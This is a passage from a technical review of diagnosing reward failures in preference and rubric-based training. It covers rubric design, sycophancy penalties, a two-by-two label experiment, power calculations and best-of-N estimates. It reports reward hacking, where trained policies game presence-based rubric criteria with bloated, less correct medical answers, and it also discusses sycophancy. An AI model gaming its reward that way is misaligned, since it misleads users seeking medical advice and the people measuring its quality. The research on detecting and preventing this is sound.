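| One great pair | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four great pairs | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four great and varied pairs | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

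Comparing one good pair with one great pair tests the theory best, because the number of pairs is the same. The great pair improved agreement more on strong answers and less on weak ones, and it produced the better policy. The last two rows fit the theory less well, because the varied pairs produced better policies despite slightly lower agreement on strong answers.

In longer runs, win rates peaked early and fell rapidly with the basic rubrics, while the refined ones delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the responses, so the win rates can't show whether its standards were sound. Scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, also rose, from 0.300 with the basic rubric to 0.351 with the varied pairs.

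### Rubrics that reward coverage

A rubric can also introduce a bias. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* separates mistakes in applying a rubric from faults in its design. To measure the mistakes, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria for which a policy had gained credit since the last checkpoint were rejected by all three judges on a panel. During training on medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% with a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a stronger one.

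The rubric's design remained a problem even with the stronger judge. When the panel compared medical answers using the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

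One likely reason is that most criteria reward an answer for containing something, such as the name of a condition or a disclaimer. These presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, and criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell slightly. The evidence is correlational, and the researchers didn't retrain a policy with the weights rebalanced.

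*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* examines adding up the criteria as another possible cause. In a sum, each criterion has a fixed value, however hard it is to meet, so easy points can make up for a missed decision. Suppose the policy meets one critical criterion 20% of the time and each of two easy ones 50% of the time. In a sum with equal weights, raising the rate for an easy criterion by 40 percentage points adds as much as raising the rate for the critical one by the same amount. If the answer earns credit only when it meets all three, and the criteria are independent, the expected credit starts at 5%. The same 40-point increase raises it to 9% when applied to an easy criterion and 15% when applied to the critical one.

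The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and had an AI judge score its answers for coverage and appropriateness. The judge scored coverage using HealthBench's detailed criteria for each question, and appropriateness using separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral.

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
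|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of the criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum, with answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Sum, with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, with one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The policy trained on the sum answered "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. Shorter answers barely helped on average, but grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. In the last row, each group also has a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care.

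None of these changes brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level, so summation explains only part of the decline. Criteria missing from the rubrics may explain some of the rest. The result also varies by subject. Appropriateness rose under a summed reward in writing tasks, while grouping the unchanged criteria recovered little of it in science.

Reducing the optimisation pressure was a poor remedy here. In a separate set of runs, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 training steps, so training would have had to stop very early to avoid the drop. A KL penalty restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to halt learning. The rubric in effect favours coverage, and applying it to more answers would not change that.

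### When a remedy doesn't fit the cause

An agreement penalty would not improve the clinical notes. The notes have no user's belief to endorse, so the penalty would be zero for every note, and the reward would still be higher for notes with invented vital signs. More generally, a penalty removes one unwanted preference but adds no information about which of the highest-scoring answers are good.

The reverse mistake is to improve a reward's ranking of the best answers when the standard is biased. If a judge overrates exhaustive answers, a rubric that better distinguishes among the answers the judge rates highest will select exhaustive ones more reliably. Higher agreement with the judge would look like progress, and only an independent measure of quality would show the harm.

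A remedy's success is only partial evidence about the cause. A sycophancy penalty worked in the OLMo models that Fel and colleagues trained, even though Blank and colleagues had traced much of the rise in sycophancy in a related model to comparisons that no evaluator had judged.

A remedy's failure can also be ambiguous. If more labels from the same evaluators bring no improvement, the evaluators may be biased, the base policy's answers may be too alike, or the developer may have bought too few labels to notice a difference, since each doubling adds so little.

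## A procedure for finding the cause in a given model

Developers can interpret a remedy's success or failure more easily if they change one thing at a time, but there is no established procedure for finding the cause. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists the way optimisation amplifies errors in a reward among the field's most important open problems. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn that a symptom such as overoptimisation can suggest a mechanism but can't identify it. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, matches symptoms to first checks. For example, if the reward rises while test scores fall, Verma advises developers to look at the separate components of the reward and audit the model's behaviour. But the book deals with rewards calculated by a program, so evaluators' tastes don't affect them.

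The procedure below is a synthesis of methods from separate studies, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Confirm the loss on questions with checked answers.
2. Give the same test to the base policy.
3. Measure true quality, evaluator approval and learned reward on the same answers.
4. Vary the optimisation pressure.
5. Vary the number of comparisons.
6. Replace the evaluators' labels with labels based on true quality.
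7. Check for traits copied from the models that wrote the training answers.

The first three steps need no new training, and sometimes they settle the matter. Steps 5 and 6 work best as a single experiment.

### Confirming the loss

A small test can show a loss that isn't real. In one of Verma's projects, the order of the results changed when the test grew from 36 samples to 500. Missing answers can also look like wrong ones. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the random seed. Two runs scored about 76% and the third 68.7%. In the third run, 41% of replies lacked the final line specified in the prompt, compared with 10% and 3% in the others. Developers should count missing answers separately from wrong ones.

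Developers can tell whether preference training caused the problem by comparing the trained model's results with the base policy's. When Yang and colleagues tested SmolLM3, an open model with three billion parameters, with factual objections, its sycophancy score was 65.9% after pretraining, 53.4% after fine-tuning on example answers and 48.0% after preference training. The score fell during preference training, even though 48.0% looks bad on its own. If sycophancy has risen, developers should also compare the two models at similar levels of firmness, so that they don't mistake a less confident model for a more suggestible one.

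Models that reason before answering need testing both with and without reasoning. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, a model trained on advice that was three-quarters harmful behaved like one trained only on correct advice, but with reasoning off, behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share increased.

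### Three scores and a range of pressures

Human judgements are the expensive part of step 3, so it matters which answers people judge. Wen and colleagues drew 200 of their 250 questions from those that the old and new models had both got right or both got wrong, which let them compare how often people approved of each model's answers when the two were equally correct. They then reweighted the results to recover the overall rates.

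For step 4, developers can plot quality against K using saved checkpoints or runs with different values of β. The curve shows whether there is a plateau, a fall or net harm, and which values of K to study further. Developers should choose K on one half of the checked questions and report quality on the other half, because a peak usually looks higher on the questions used to find it.

### Crossing label source with label count

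The central experiment is to train four models from the same base policy, two on evaluators' labels and two on labels based on true quality. Within each pair, one model is trained on the number of comparisons the developers used and the other on many more. In this invented example, quality is the share of correct answers, and the base policy scores 0.60.

| Source of labels | Actual number | Much larger number |
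|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| True quality | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The model in use scores 0.61, so preference training has barely helped. The evaluator effect, the gain from switching to true labels, is 0.68 − 0.61 = 0.07 with the actual number of comparisons and 0.72 − 0.66 = 0.06 with the larger number. The data effect, the gain from adding comparisons, is 0.66 − 0.61 = 0.05 with evaluators' labels and 0.72 − 0.68 = 0.04 with true labels. The interaction is the difference between the two evaluator effects, 0.01, which is also the difference between the two data effects. Making both changes gains 0.11, which is 0.07 + 0.04 if the labels change first and 0.05 + 0.06 if the comparisons are added first.

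Both causes matter here, but evaluators' mistakes matter slightly more. A developer who buys more labels from the same people should expect to gain about 0.05, compared with 0.07 from labelling the existing pairs correctly.

The interaction would be large if only the model with few evaluator labels did badly, say 0.61 against 0.71 or more for the other three. That would mean a slight bias did harm only because there were too few data to outweigh it. The interaction would also be large if extra evaluator labels lowered quality, to 0.55 for example, which would mean the model was learning a wrong preference more reliably.

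The best of the four models gets 28% of the questions wrong. To find out why, developers can optimise true quality directly at the same K, as Wen and colleagues did in their control. Suppose this raises accuracy to 80%. Then 8 of the 28 percentage points come from the reward model, which may be unable to represent the difference between right and wrong answers or may need still more data. The other 20 come from the base policy and the limit on K. If the base policy answers a question correctly with probability p, making it always answer correctly takes at least log(1/p) nats, which is 0.5 nats at p = 0.6 and 6.9 at p = 0.001.

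### Keeping the comparison fair

The four models should differ only in their labels. Aouad and colleagues similarly kept the same initial model, order of comparisons and test answers throughout their study of label noise. Keeping K equal takes more care when developers train policies. True labels contradict one another less than evaluators' labels do, so a reward model fitted to true labels tends to give wider score gaps, and the same β then moves the policy further. Developers can adjust β for each model or compare checkpoints with the same measured K.

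True labels also need a rule for ties. If 60% of the base policy's answers to every question are right, 52% of pairs contain two right answers or two wrong ones. An evaluator who cared only about correctness would choose between them at random, so the label can be random too. Dropping these pairs could hide the problem, because a preference for confident language may show most clearly when both answers are wrong.

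Switching to true labels removes evaluators' random mistakes as well as their shared tastes. These mistakes largely average out in the larger dataset, so 0.06 is a better estimate of the bias than 0.07. The developers could also add random errors to the true labels. If two evaluators agree on 68% of pairs, and each independently departs from the common view at the same rate e, then (1 − e)² + e² = 0.68, which gives e = 0.2. The developers would then reverse 20% of the true labels in pairs that contain one right and one wrong answer.

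If collecting many more evaluator labels would cost too much, developers can train on a half, a quarter and an eighth of the existing labels. If quality keeps rising up to the full set, scarce data are probably part of the cause. If quality levels off, that is weaker evidence against scarce data, because each doubling of the labels improves quality so little.

### Traits copied from teachers

The two-by-two experiment can't isolate a trait that all four models have copied. If one teacher wrote most of the correct answers, true labels will also favour that teacher's answers, and the student may learn the teacher's other habits, as OLMo 3 seems to have done.

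To test for copying, developers can keep the same prompts, have a single model write both answers in each pair, and label the better one. This test should come before the two-by-two experiment when models wrote the training answers and nobody judged them. If the unwanted behaviour disappears after retraining on these pairs, a difference between the original teachers is a likely cause. Blank and colleagues recommend choosing teachers with similar rates of sycophancy, which in practice means having a judge select answers from a large pool of models.

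| Pattern | Likely cause | Next test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base policy does just as badly | An earlier training stage, or a limit on the model's ability | Test earlier checkpoints | Better example answers or a stronger base policy |
| True labels help, but more evaluator labels don't | What evaluators favour | Give the evaluators more time or information | Better-informed evaluators, or a penalty on the favoured feature |
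| More labels help, and their source matters little | Scarce comparisons | Add comparisons on new prompts | More comparisons or less optimisation pressure |
| Only the model with few evaluator labels does badly | A slight bias combined with scarce comparisons | Double the number of evaluator labels | More labels or better ones, whichever cost less |
| All four models stay close to the base policy | Base answers that are too alike, or rewards that barely differ | Select among stored answers by true quality | A stronger base policy if selection fails; best-of-N or rescaled rewards if it works |
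| All four models fall below the base policy, but best-of-N with the same rewards doesn't | The training process, for example through forgetting | Test skills that the comparisons didn't cover | Fewer updates, or practice on the lost skills |
| The loss disappears when one model writes both answers | A trait copied from a teacher | Measure the trait in each teacher | Teachers with similar rates of the trait |

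### How many questions and training runs

Effects of 0.04 to 0.07 are easy to miss. All four models should answer the same questions, so that developers can analyse the difference on each question instead of comparing two averages. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ at the 5% significance level, it is

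n = 7.85 · (ω² + 2s²/m) / δ².

Here ω² measures how much the real difference between the two models varies across questions, s² is the variance among repeated answers to the same question, and m is the number of answers each model gives per question. With Miller's illustrative values, ω² = 1/9 and s² = 1/6, detecting a difference of 0.06 takes 969 questions if each model answers each question once, or 315 if each answers ten times. With ten answers, detecting a difference of 0.04 takes about 709 questions. Detecting the interaction of 0.01 would take roughly 23,000 questions, so in practice nobody could tell it from zero.

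Pairing and repeated answers can let a small test detect much smaller differences between models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, using both lowers the smallest detectable gap between typical models from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4.

Related questions contain less information than the same number of independent ones. When several questions concern the same passage, or reword the same problem, the analysis should treat them as a cluster. Miller found that the correct standard error on one reading test was three times the one calculated without clustering.

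More questions can't compensate for a single unlucky training run. The three Greek runs had a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points. For a 90% chance of detecting a difference Δ between two training recipes, Kirouane and Petrocheilos use

runs per recipe = 2 · (3.24 · standard deviation / Δ)².

If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, a developer needs 12 runs per recipe to detect a 6-point gap and 26 to detect a 4-point gap. The 4.4-point figure comes from supervised fine-tuning, and preference training may vary less. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), five DPO runs with different seeds on a different task improved one score by an average of 0.089, with a standard deviation of only 0.010. If a developer's runs had a standard deviation of only one percentage point, two per recipe would be enough to detect a 4-point gap.

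Developers therefore need to measure the variation in their own runs, and three runs aren't enough to do this well. If results follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation extends from about half the estimate to six times it. With five runs, it extends from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. Each repeat should include refitting the reward model, and models trained on fewer comparisons should use a different random subset each time.

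### Intervals, judges and length

Every estimated effect needs an uncertainty interval. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. An interval is especially useful when an experiment detects no effect, because it shows how large an effect could have been missed. Kaplan also recommends a null test, which compares two samples of answers from the same model. If the measured difference is larger than chance would explain, something is wrong with the measurement.

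Testing several values of K and several kinds of prompt produces many comparisons, and some will look significant by chance. The software library *evalci* (2026) can correct for this with Holm's method. For 20 comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. The correction has to include every comparison the developers made, not just the ones they want to report.

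The judge that measures quality should have played no part in training. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel in a before-and-after comparison if they stay the same, unless the change falls entirely within the judge's blind spots. This argument is reasonable for a judge that the model has never trained against, but it fails for one that supplied the reward, because optimisation moves answers towards that judge's blind spots.

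Developers should report answer quality both with and without an adjustment for length. Kirouane and Petrocheilos reject any behavioural measure that correlates with output length, and comparing answers of similar length shows whether a judge merely prefers longer ones. But if training makes answers worse by padding them, adjusting for length would remove the harm that the developers are looking for.

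The test questions must also be kept out of preference training and not be used to decide when to stop it. Some should include a user's false belief, and others should cover the same subjects without one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, also recommends held-out human judgements and adversarial prompts.

### A cheaper version with stored answers

Developers can use best-of-N to avoid training 48 policies, twelve for each of the four models. They sample a large set of answers from the base policy once, check them all, and fit four kinds of reward model, one for each combination of label source and label count. Each reward model then ranks the same stored answers.

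Developers can estimate the quality of best-of-N without drawing new samples. They sort the S stored answers to a question from lowest to highest reward and calculate

quality at N = Σ qᵢ · C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(S, N), summing from i = N to S,

where qᵢ is the quality of the answer in position i and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This averages over every possible group of N answers. With four stored answers and N = 2, for example, the top answer wins three of the six possible pairs, the second wins two and the third wins one. Aouad and colleagues used this kind of estimate because it greatly reduces random variation. Using the same N for all four reward models also keeps the optimisation pressure equal.

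If the original training used DPO, developers can rank the stored answers by the log-ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one, instead of using a separate reward model. To check quickly for sycophancy, they can measure the reward tilt on the same answers, as Shapira and colleagues did with answers written to agree with the user or correct them.

The best-of-N version misses effects that occur only when the model's parameters change, such as forgetting or slow learning from rewards that barely differ. With 1,000 stored answers per question, it also can't test a K above 6.9 nats. Before relying on its diagnosis, developers should train at least the model that uses the actual number of evaluator labels and check that the trained model's quality changes in the same direction as best-of-N at a similar K.

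### When nobody can check the answer

For advice, essays and many research questions, developers have to estimate q. Wen and colleagues say their ideal reward usually comes from a group of experts with no time limit, and the answer key for QuALITY came from three to five people working that way. Experts might also have sources or know how a decision turned out. They shouldn't know which model wrote an answer, and at least two should judge each answer independently.

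Random errors by the experts make every effect look smaller. If experts misjudge 10% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, a true difference of 0.06 appears as 0.048, and detecting it takes at least 1.56 times as many questions. Errors that the experts share with the original evaluators are worse, because if both groups like the same confident tone, the measured evaluator effect may shrink to zero while the bias remains.

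Developers can test their experts by inserting a factual error or a false citation into sound answers and counting how often the experts notice. Kaplan used the same idea to calibrate a measure of behaviour, by training models on known shares of harmful advice. Developers can also give different groups of experts 3 minutes, 30 minutes and 3 hours to judge the same answers. If the apparent evaluator effect keeps growing with more time, even the group given 3 hours is probably still missing errors.

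Signals inside the model can't yet replace this work. Wen and colleagues tried a probe that had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model deliberately given a tendency to write them. The probe did little better than chance on wrong programs from their preference-trained model.
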